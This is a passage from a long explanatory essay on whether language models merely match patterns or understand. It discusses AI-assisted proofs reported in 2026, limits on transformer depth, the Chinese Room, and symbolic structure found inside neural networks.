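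A critic could say that people can reason but sometimes fail to. Studdiford and Lupyan cite an earlier experiment in which people who could state the rule for even numbers still sometimes called 798 odd. Nobody concludes that these people don't know the rule. But the critic then has to accept the same explanation for a model's errors, or show that the model lacks the ability to reason. Studdiford and Lupyan did find heads that respond to form, so a wrong answer about a painting doesn't show that the model has no representation of "north of".

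Similar errors also don't prove that people and models share a mechanism. Block's machine would make human mistakes if its programmers filled it with human replies, and language models learn from text in which people make such mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan intervened on the models but could only observe the people, so their evidence that models match patterns is better than their evidence that people do.

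The riddles and the everyday problems also test for opposite faults. A model gets the riddles wrong when it follows the familiar form of a question and misses a detail that changes the answer. It gets the everyday problems wrong when it lets a detail affect an answer that depends only on the form. People call both faults pattern matching. To avoid them, a reasoner needs to know which details matter, and that varies from one problem to the next.

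### The mathematical results of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. In an ironically titled post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains it by imagining that each whole number x is prime with probability 1/ln x. Under the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the expected number by little more than √n. Up to a million, the expected number is about 78,630 and the actual number is 78,498. Since 1859, mathematicians had wanted a proof that the difference stays this small.

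The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code compiles, that its final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a further check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

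Other results followed within days. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This conjecture, open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The conjecture is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

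These results show that the system as a whole did not look up the answers. Nobody had published a proof of either statement, so the training data contained none to retrieve. Block's machine could have produced one only if its programmers had known it.

They also rule out blind search. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of just 100 characters, too many in practice for a program to generate them all and check each one with Lean, so something has to narrow the choice enormously. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, compares the process to the work of a research team. Some AI agents plan an approach and divide the work into intermediate statements, which they often attempt to prove at the same time. Other agents compare how these attempts are going and drop the ones that lead nowhere.

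Several kinds of pattern matching remain possible. The system may look up known theorems and standard techniques, as human mathematicians do. It may choose its next step because the problem resembles one it has seen, which would be template matching within a longer search. It may also be content-sensitive, and prove a lemma more easily when the notation is familiar. A finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed for such reasons.

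Substitution of fragments is the hardest to assess. The Riemann proof clearly uses a great deal of existing mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told *Quanta Magazine* that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That does not show whether Claude only recombined known arguments, and nobody can compute the coverage of its training data to find out. Even a very original proof would not show that the steps behind it were something other than matching, because rewriting systems can carry out any computation by matching and replacing symbols.

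The proofs do undermine the idea that a system built on such steps must stay close to its training data. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on for years. She found the proof horribly written but said it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists had tried.

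Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, is less impressed by the Riemann proof. Marcus likens it to the brute force of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and had not heard of any new technique in it. It is too early to tell whether it contains one. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and no human has read the whole proof.

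De Toffoli and Duede make this their main complaint in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, because they think a proof should give people insight they can share. If they are right, the result has less value for mathematicians, but that would not make it any easier to produce by lookup.

### Where the system ends

So far "the system" has meant whatever produced the answer, but that can be several different things. A single pass through a language model does a fixed amount of computation and gives probabilities for one token. No single pass proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof is not a direct counterexample to the claim that the network just matches patterns in a single pass.

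A model and its written reasoning together form a larger system. This system makes thousands of passes, and each pass can use the text produced by earlier ones, so the text serves as memory. With that memory, the whole process could follow an algorithm even if every pass only matches patterns, just as a rewriting system can follow an algorithm even though each of its rules only replaces symbols. The memory can also be spread across several texts. In an annotated record that Anthropic published of a Claude agent working on a mathematical problem, the agent kept its notes and proofs in files, and its "referees" were other Claude agents.

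Adding Lean changes the system again, because its checker tests whether each step follows from the rules, regardless of what the step is about. If a misleading resemblance causes the model to propose a false lemma, Lean will not accept a proof of it, and the model has to try something else. The content of a problem can therefore affect what the model proposes, while the combined system accepts or rejects proofs purely by their form.

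The size of the Riemann proof shows why a checker matters. Rubinstein counts 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations that the main results rely on. If each had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance that the whole proof was sound would be about one in three million. When the proof appeared, Aaronson noted that several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, but none with one had.

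Marcus would also count the people involved as part of the system. Alpöge guided Claude over months, and the work relied on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that many people built over years. Marcus concludes that current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone. But the amount of guidance varies. Torres notes that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. An August 2026 paper on the Riemann zeta function, the function behind the hypothesis, lists Claude as its author and attributes the argument to Claude, but credits a person with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

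Where to draw the system's boundary depends on the claim. Errors that Lean caught aren't evidence that the neural network itself reasons reliably. But Lean has to be included when judging whether AI can carry out long, exact arguments, if the AI in question comes with it. For either claim, it is useful to remove one component and test what the rest can still do, as researchers do with attention heads.

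The same problem arises with people. Studdiford and Lupyan note that people often succeed at formal reasoning with the help of diagrams and procedures on paper. We usually credit the person with the result, but we don't expect them to multiply six-digit numbers in their head. When we compare people with models, we should draw the boundary of the system in the same place for both. Fascendini and colleagues let people think about each riddle for as long as they wanted, but required the models to answer without extended reasoning.

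## Arguments from how a network is built to whether it understands

Some people deny that a chatbot understands anything without looking at what it can do, because they think its construction settles the matter. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every neuron matches patterns.
2. A network is nothing but neurons.
3. Anything made only of pattern matchers only matches patterns.
4. Anything that only matches patterns does not understand.

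If all of these claims are true, no neural network understands anything, and even if one proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would not be evidence that it understands.

### Testing the premises

Every neuron matches patterns in the sense of template matching, because it scores its input against its weights. Transformers also have attention heads, so they are not made only of neurons. A critic can add attention heads to the list of pattern-matching parts, because they compare vectors too. But a list of parts leaves out how they are connected, and the same transistors can make a radio or a calculator depending on how they are wired.

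The step from the parts to the whole is the weakest, because only some properties carry over. A machine whose parts are all steel is itself steel, and a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. But a house may be too heavy to lift even if every brick in it is light enough. A critic therefore needs a reason to think that pattern matching carries over. Template matching doesn't always do so, since two neurons can together detect whether two numbers are equal, which neither could do alone. This refutes the general rule that a network built from template matchers can only match templates, though it doesn't show that any particular trained network does more.

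People are also made of parts that understand nothing. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's remark that we are made of "mindless robots and nothing else", meaning our cells. If a whole could never understand more than its parts, people could not understand anything either. A critic can reply that a person is more than a collection of cells, but then the argument depends on a theory of persons as well as facts about neurons.

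Whether a pattern matcher can understand depends on what "pattern matcher" means. A system that only looks up answers, like Block's conversation machine, plausibly doesn't understand them, but a neuron doesn't look anything up. If matching patterns means letting irrelevant content affect the answer, people do it too, as the questions about soup and stoves showed. None of the four senses defined earlier makes every premise of the argument plausible.

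A critic could define pattern matching more broadly, so that a system matches patterns if it only carries out formal operations on numbers or symbols. The first three premises are then roughly true, because a combination of formal operations is itself a formal operation. But the last premise becomes the claim that no computation amounts to understanding. Some philosophers hold this view, but facts about neurons don't support it.

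### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks some higher-level capacity just because it can be described in simple, low-level terms. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of neurons firing.

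Some critics argue that a language model lacks a capacity such as understanding because it only does statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. These descriptions may be accurate, but the critic still has to explain why a system that fits them could not have the capacity. Millière and Buckner accept the argument if it comes with evidence that such a system could not.

Their examples show that the inference is invalid, but they are not evidence that language models understand. After all, most collections of hammers and strings don't produce harmony. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the hypothesis that a language model is like Block's machine and looking for evidence against it. They think a model's design, training objective, size and training data often aren't enough to settle the question, so researchers also have to study how trained models behave and what happens inside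 them.

### Whether descriptions at different levels compete

List argues that an accurate low-level description of an AI system doesn't make a higher-level description wrong. Electricity flows through a computer's chips, and the computer also runs applications that no engineer could understand by following the electricity. In the same way, an AI system may follow an algorithm and also have beliefs and goals.

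List argues that the usefulness of talking about a system's beliefs and goals is evidence that it has them, against the objection that such talk is only a useful shorthand for what the algorithm does. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, and if we can't explain a system well without assuming that it has goals, we have similar evidence for those goals. This evidence can mislead. The easiest way to predict Block's machine would be to treat it as an intelligent person, although it has only a list of replies. List can accept this, because List takes a successful explanation to be a sign of agency, not its definition.

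A deeper objection is that if the activity of a network's neurons is enough to produce its answer, beliefs and goals seem to have no role in causing it. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this objection for human minds, but it applies to networks too. The description in terms of neurons would then replace the one in terms of beliefs and goals as the account of what caused the answer.

List's account of causes offers a reply. A state makes the difference to an action if the action would still have happened in similar circumstances with the state, but would not have happened without it. Suppose a model writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and many slightly different patterns of activity can represent a plural subject. Swapping one of these patterns for another leaves the verb unchanged, while swapping it for a pattern that represents a singular subject changes the verb to "is".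 The subject's number, rather than the exact pattern of activity, therefore makes the difference to the verb.

A follower of Kim can object that the neurons still produce the effect, whatever makes the difference to it. But someone studying a network usually wants to know what would have to change for the answer to change, and List's account addresses that question. The account also requires researchers to look for the relevant cause case by case. Sometimes they find it at a low level, as with the six neurons that make a model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an".

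Higher-level descriptions can also conflict. When a model compares two lengths, "it converts the units" and "it favours the larger numeral" predict different answers to the same question, so they can't both be right.

### "Just next-token prediction"

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) examine the most common low-level description of language models, that they predict the next token. They ask why a hard-nosed critic should stop at tokens, when one could equally call the model a number cruncher. If the reason is that developers trained the model to predict tokens, then by the same standard it is also a question answerer, because developers trained it further to answer questions and give advice.

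Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with two household products. They count Play-Doh as a toy because, although it began as a wallpaper cleaner, its makers added colours and moulds for children. Many people use WD-40, a fluid for displacing water, as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues still consider it only a water displacer because its makers don't seem to have changed the formula for that purpose.

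This argument is about what a language model is for, which is a separate question from what it can do. WD-40 does lubricate, whatever its makers intended. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text might be able to reason, and a model trained to give good advice might give bad advice.

Their argument about explanation is stronger. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so this fact can't explain why only the first can answer questions about pitchers of the 1970s. The models did learn from different texts, but an explanation based on what those texts were about and what each model retained from them already goes beyond next-token prediction.

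Grzankowski and colleagues compare the view they reject to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. A gene can spread by copying itself even if this disrupts the rest of the genome, while selection on whole genomes favours genes that work together. A biologist who follows only single genes will miss this conflict. In their comparison, a model assembles a text by predicting tokens, but the text makes sense because of the associations the model has learned among many tokens.

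Their main example of the opposing view comes from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he called it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does. In the same passage, he found it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen, and wrote that cutting and pasting training text could not do this. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejected the reductionist reading and explained that the original paper was about when words such as "belief" are appropriate.

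Shanahan distinguishes the bare model, which turns text into probabilities, from the systems that developers build around it. The bare model may predict "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Shanahan argues that this is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, because the model can't check its words against the world. He finds it more reasonable to attribute beliefs to a chatbot, which at least does something. It is more reasonable still if the system can see images, retrieve web pages or run programs, and most reasonable if it has a body and can go and check whether a pot is full of water.

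Shanahan is therefore cautious mainly because of a system's relation to its surroundings, which a description of its parts leaves out. Shanahan is more open about reasoning, because an inference can be valid whatever it is about. To trust a model's reasoning fully, Shanahan would want to find a mechanism inside it whose causal steps mirror those of a valid argument, a standard close to causal abstraction.

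In the 2022 paper, Shanahan described a model trained further on people's preferences as a slightly skewed model of human text. That description now looks dated because developers also train models on tasks whose results a program can check, which rewards a correct answer even if nobody has ever written it.

### What a network cannot do in one pass

A low-level fact about a system can show that it lacks a capacity if someone proves that no system built that way can have it. The best examples concern the number of layers in a transformer.

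A transformer might be given a list of towns, with one road leading out of each, and asked where a traveller will be after eight roads. Following the roads one at a time takes eight steps. A faster method first works out, for every town at once, where two roads lead, then uses those results to find where four roads lead, and then eight. This takes three rounds, and 20 rounds are enough for about a million roads. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the journey, but the number of layers in a transformer stays the same.

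*Let Me Think!* (2025) connects this limit to TC⁰, a class of problems defined using networks of threshold units, which check whether enough of their inputs are active. A problem is in TC⁰ if such networks can solve it for inputs of every length while their depth stays fixed and their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These networks can closely imitate any transformer with a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions, deciding whether a route connects two points on a map is not in TC⁰, so no transformer of fixed depth can do it in one pass for maps of every size.

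Wider layers don't remove the limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ if its width grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

Written intermediate steps do help, because each new token starts another pass through all the layers, which *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes as resetting the depth to zero. How much a model gains depends on the number of steps. The table combines results from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), which use slightly different idealised transformers:

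| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and no others |
| No limit | Everything that any computer can compute |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* presents the gap between TC⁰ and the larger classes as a conjecture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves, without assuming this gap, that writing out intermediate steps expands what transformers can compute when they store every number with the same limited precision.

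These results apply to inputs of every length, so they don't rule out an 80-layer model that solves every case short enough to fit in its context window. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) adds that a limit on what transformers can compute is also a limit on what they can learn. But a proof that some choice of weights would solve a problem doesn't show that training will find those weights.

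The proofs derive the limit from the fixed number of layers. Template matching by neurons would not be enough to derive it. The proofs also don't establish whether a network understands the problem. Nobody can follow a thousand roads on a map at a glance, but a person who traces them one at a time may still understand the map.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made an argument against computer understanding that applies to every program, however many steps it takes. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules for handling the symbols and passes out replies that seem to come from a fluent speaker, but understands neither the questions nor the replies. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand Chinese just by running a program, since it has nothing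 the person lacks.

Defenders of the *systems reply* say that Searle looked for understanding at the wrong level. In their view, the whole system understands Chinese, including the rule book, and the person is only one component of it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn 2026) also allows understanding to be spread over several components, and gives honeybees as an example. A bee that finds nectar dances to signal its direction and distance, and other bees watch several dances and in effect average them before flying out. The colony finds the nectar even though no single bee can do the trigonometry.

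Searle replied by imagining that the person memorises the rule book, does all the work mentally and leaves the room. He argued that the person still wouldn't understand Chinese, and that the system couldn't either, because everything in the system would now be in the person.

A defender can answer that the person runs the system without being identical to it. List similarly attributes any free will to the AI system that a computer runs, not to the computer as a physical device. Someone could memorise a chess program's code and produce brilliant moves without knowing that the symbols referred to chess. Asking this person about the game would reveal nothing about how well the program plays. But a defender who gives this answer must accept that a person's head could contain an understanding of Chinese that the person knows nothing about, which Searle found implausible.

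The size of the task may also distort our intuitions. To run a language model with 70 billion weights by hand, the person would have to do about 70 billion multiplications for each token, which would take more than 2,000 years at one per second. Imagining someone with a book is a poor guide to whether such a process could amount to understanding.

The systems reply does not refute Searle's underlying claim that rules about the shapes of symbols can never give the symbols meaning. If that claim is true, it applies to the whole system as much as to the person. But the Chinese room story doesn't prove it, because we would expect the person not to understand Chinese whether or not the system does. The systems reply also gives no reason to think that the system does understand.

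### When good answers mislead

People also reason in the opposite direction, from a system's good answers to its parts or procedure. A model's proof of a theorem about prime numbers doesn't show that any of its neurons understands number theory, just as a house can be heavy without containing a heavy brick. A model that adds correctly may not be carrying digits, even if the explanation it generates describes carrying them.

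*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor assumes the student has mastered arithmetic, but the student does no better than chance on other instructors' tests. Perhaps the tutor reused questions and the student memorised the answers.

A model's failures can also be misleading evidence about whether it understands. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as three tokens and have no direct access to its letters. Similarly, many people who know the story of Noah answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, because they don't notice the wrong name.

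Even a wide range of good answers may not show how a model produces them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe these models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes sports in general more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely.

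A model's mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the form of simple logical arguments, but mechanisms that respond to content sometimes override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument when the premises are absurd, for example that all vegetations are institutions. A model can therefore contain a sound procedure and still give an answer that the procedure would not produce.

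### Looking for understanding inside

If neither the simplicity of a network's parts nor the quality of its answers settles whether it understands, one can ask what kind of internal organisation would count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how things are connected, and they sort the connections they find in language models into three tiers.

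The lowest tier, *conceptual understanding*, connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. The feature was most active only when the bridge was present. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but such an extreme setting is weaker evidence about its ordinary role.

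The middle tier, *state-of-the-world understanding*, connects concepts into facts. For instance, a feed-forward layer might respond to the bridge feature by activating a feature for San Francisco. A model at this tier can also track a changing situation. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. One move in Othello can flip many of the opponent's discs. In one test, the model made legal moves even in games that began with an opening excluded from its training.

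Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from Othello-GPT's activity with linear classifiers, once they labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When they changed the network's internal record of a disc, it predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is stronger evidence than the amplified bridge feature, because the researchers could say in advance which moves the change should make legal. The network seemed to rely less on the record near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler heuristics were enough by then.

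The highest tier, *principled understanding*, connects many facts through one rule. The main example is the network that first memorised sums modulo 113 and then learned a procedure that computes them all. Beckmann and Queloz describe this procedure as the clock algorithm. Other researchers dispute that description, but Beckmann and Queloz's point requires only that the procedure is general. They call this understanding "crystallised" because the procedure is fixed once training ends, and contrast it with the "fluid" ability to work out a new rule while solving a problem.

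A pocket calculator also contains a compact procedure for adding, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Distinguishing the two cases by the fact that the network learned its procedure, while engineers designed the calculator's, implies that a second network with the same weights copied in by hand would understand nothing, even though it behaved identically. A better answer is that a general procedure amounts to understanding only in a system that also has the lower tiers. The modular addition network has very little of the lower tiers, so it is a doubtful example of understanding, even though it is a good example of a principle.

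Freeborn proposes a deliberately minimal account that could apply to any machine. A system has *systematic understanding* of a property of some target if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, called bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to the target.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

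Freeborn distinguishes a model from memorised data using Dennett's test for real patterns, which requires a description shorter than the data it replaces. Kepler's ellipse, for example, is a short description that generates positions of Mars like those listed in Tycho Brahe's tables. A system's predictions must also hold under changes that don't affect the property being modelled, because the system might have compressed an accidental regularity in its training data.

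On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and a curve fitter can have some. A feed-forward network with ReLU neurons divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each, so it literally fits a surface made of flat pieces. Freeborn argues that such a surface can still have the same structure as the target.

Freeborn trained a small network on 262,144 points in and around a doughnut-shaped surface. For each point, the network learned a number that is zero exactly on the surface. The training examples had no labels for holes, but the learned surface has a hole. The network only returns a number for each point, and a conventional program reconstructs the surface and counts its holes. Freeborn includes that program in the system that understands. If the system is the network alone, it contains the information about the hole but can't output it.

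Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often meet the four conditions, but that their understanding is "fractured". The systems make good predictions using many local pieces that share few general principles, and their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the target. This would help explain why a system can solve a hard problem and then fail at one that people find easy.

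Freeborn does not extend this verdict to language models, because two questions would need separate evidence: whether a model understands language, and whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world that language describes. Freeborn also does not try to explain what makes an internal state about something, and assumes only that physical systems can have such states. Someone who accepts Searle's claim about symbols would reject that assumption for computer programs, whatever researchers found inside them.

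## Symbols and vectors: the dispute over the right level for describing thought

Searle doubted that a program could give its symbols meaning. In another dispute from the 1980s, both sides assumed that a mind has internal states that represent things, but they disagreed about the form of those states. They might be symbols, separate units that combine like the words of a sentence, or the vectors that neural networks pass from layer to layer.

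In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued for symbols. They were attacking *connectionism*, the theory that the mind is a neural network. Their argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic.
2. Symbol systems explain why it is.
3. A network that has no symbols inside does not explain it.
4. A network that has symbols inside merely implements a symbol system.

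### The argument from systematicity

Thought is *systematic* if the ability to have one thought comes with the ability to have related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning English from a phrase book. A tourist might memorise "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Any native speaker who can say one can say the other, but may know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn expected most animals to be systematic too. If you can teach an animal to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, you can probably teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

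A symbol system explains this because its complex representations contain simpler ones as parts. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have the same parts in a different arrangement, so a system that can build one can build the other. The system's processes also depend on how the parts are arranged. For example, a machine might write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape, whatever P and Q are.

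In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one unit might stand for "A and B" and activate another unit that stands for A. The letter A would appear in both labels on a diagram, but the labels don't affect the computation, and no part of the first unit stands for A. A designer could therefore include this connection and leave out the matching one from "C and D" to C. The theory of such networks doesn't explain why we never meet a person who can draw only one of these inferences.

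One could try to fix this with separate units for "John as the one who loves" and "the girl as the one who is loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a unit for John as lover has no more in common with a unit for John as beloved than with a unit for "has a handle". There would be no particular reason to expect a network with the lover unit to have the beloved unit too.

They accepted that a designer could build a network whose states have the right parts, but they thought this would only show how to make a symbol system out of neurons. *Systematicity redux* presents the result as a dilemma for connectionists. Either they fail to explain systematicity, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought (Fodor's name for the mind's symbol system) and so offer no alternative to it.

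### Why the dilemma depends on levels

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that scientists describe the world at many levels, from quarks to galaxies, and that the account at one level may look nothing like the account at the next. Their own claim concerns the level at which states represent the world. They do not dispute that the brain is a network of neurons, but they object to inferring from this that reasoning is the spread of activation from one idea to another. The VAX, a computer of the time, was also a network of simple switching elements, but at the level at which it processed symbols, it was organised like any other conventional computer.

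Critics of neural networks raised this objection in 1988, but now defenders of language models raise it against the redescription argument.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that many connectionists were already trying to represent structure in networks, so the main disagreement could not be about whether representations have structure. The remaining dispute is over the last step of the argument, the claim that a network with structured states is only an implementation.

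Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected this step. In his account, the activity of a single unit usually represents something finer than any concept we have a word for. He called this the subconceptual level, which lies between neurons and concepts. At this level, the network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once. It may seem to follow hard rules when described in terms of concepts, but those rules typically fit its behaviour only approximately because it does not work by applying them. *Connectionist Reduction of Rule Interpretation* (Smolensky, 1987) also describes the relation between the brain and a connectionist model as approximate.

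In an ordinary implementation, someone who knows the program can predict the computer's output without thinking about transistors, unless one of them breaks. If Smolensky is right, a symbolic description of a neural network sometimes gives the wrong prediction even when nothing has broken, and only a lower-level description explains why.

Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that symbols could support reasoning if their meanings were only approximately the same from one use to the next. Smolensky had suggested that a network might represent coffee somewhat differently in "can with coffee" and "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn responded with the example of inferring that turtles are slower than Ferraris because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" means the same thing each time. If the meanings were only similar, someone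 would have to explain what kind of similarity is enough.

The debate has left three main positions:

- *Eliminativism*: psychologists can drop symbols from their theories, as physicists dropped caloric, the fluid that was once supposed to carry heat.
- *Implementationalism*: a network can do what a symbol system does only by implementing one.
- *Limitivism*, which is Smolensky's view: symbols have a central place in explaining what a network does, but real networks only approximate a symbol system.

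### Binding words to roles

People argued about these positions for decades before they could examine a network that was fluent in a language. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, looked for symbols in such networks.

If a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, because addition ignores order. A *tensor product representation*, which Smolensky proposed in the 1980s, avoids this by giving a vector to each role, such as subject or object, as well as to each word. To bind a word to a role, it multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of products. The sum of these grids represents the sentence.

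Let the vector for "cats" be (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" (3, 1). Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). The verb would need a role of its own, but it is the same in both sentences, so the table leaves it out. Each pair of brackets is one row of a grid:

| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | cats: (1, 1), (2, 2) | dogs: (3, 3), (1, 1) |
| Object | dogs: (3, −3), (1, −1) | cats: (1, −1), (2, −2) |
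| Sum | (4, −2), (3, 1) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

The two sums differ, so they preserve word order. No single number in either sum belongs to one word, but we can still recover the words. For the first sentence, halving the dot product of each row with the subject role gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which form the vector for "cats". The same calculation with the object role gives 3 and 1, the vector for "dogs".

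McCoy and colleagues use a slightly more general formula:

E = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

Here each f is the vector for a word or other item, each r is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b turn the grid into an ordinary vector, and may also stretch, rotate and shift it. The result can look like a random list of numbers even though it has a completely regular structure.

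### Replacing a network's vectors

The team's method, DISCOVER, tests whether this formula can replace part of a trained network. Suppose a network reverses lists of letters. Its first half turns the list into a vector, and its second half turns that vector into the reversed list. The researchers choose a set of roles, such as "first letter" and "second letter". They then adjust the f's, the r's, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's. Finally, they give the second half the formula's vectors instead of the first half's and count how often it still produces the right list.

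They tried this with four network designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and design, and 97.3% in the other.

The formula could easily have failed. If the roles are positions from the left, for example, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS has to equal the vector for VMZ, and most functions do not behave like that. Roles based on position from the left worked poorly for a network that reversed lists. Giving every letter the same role also worked poorly, except when the network's task was to put letters into alphabetical order, which does not depend on their original order. A scheme with 729 roles did worse than the successful one, which had 21. Because the formula can fail, the test is much stricter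 than one that uses the flexible non-linear maps that can find any algorithm in any network.

The team then studied seven large language models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS 20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, but no obvious single vector for a sentence. The researchers guessed that the vector at the full stop would contain information about all the words before it. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, and then gave this network the formula's vector instead.

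For short sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", either vector always gave a perfect reconstruction. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. The vectors at the full stop therefore seem to record word order more than sentence structure.

Since a newly trained network did the reconstruction, these tests do not show that the language models use this structure themselves. To find out, the researchers studied GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, in four domains where people have traditionally relied on symbols:

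- *Arithmetic*: problems such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- *Logic*: choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises.
- *Computer code*: predicting what a short program returns.
- *Language*: making a sentence passive, changing its tense or turning it into a question.

On its own, GPT-OSS got 76% of the logic problems and 94% of the passive sentences right, and more than 96% on each of the other tasks. The team then replaced the vectors for the varying parts of each problem, in all 25 layers, with vectors computed from the formula, and had the model answer using those. In the best version of the formula, each token's vector represents that token and all earlier ones, with roles specific to the task. With this version, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task.

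### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

The formula also lets a researcher change one part of a sentence inside the network. For example, in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researcher can subtract the formula's vector for "clever" as an adjective describing the subject and add its vector for "clever" as an adjective describing the object. The network then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula supplies the change, so the researcher doesn't need to copy activity from a run on the second sentence, as in activation patching.

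When GPT-OSS had to put sentences into the present tense, edits that moved an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time. Moving a clause such as "who recommended the astronauts" worked 95.8% of the time, although the model also had to change a verb in the clause to agree with its new subject. Changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

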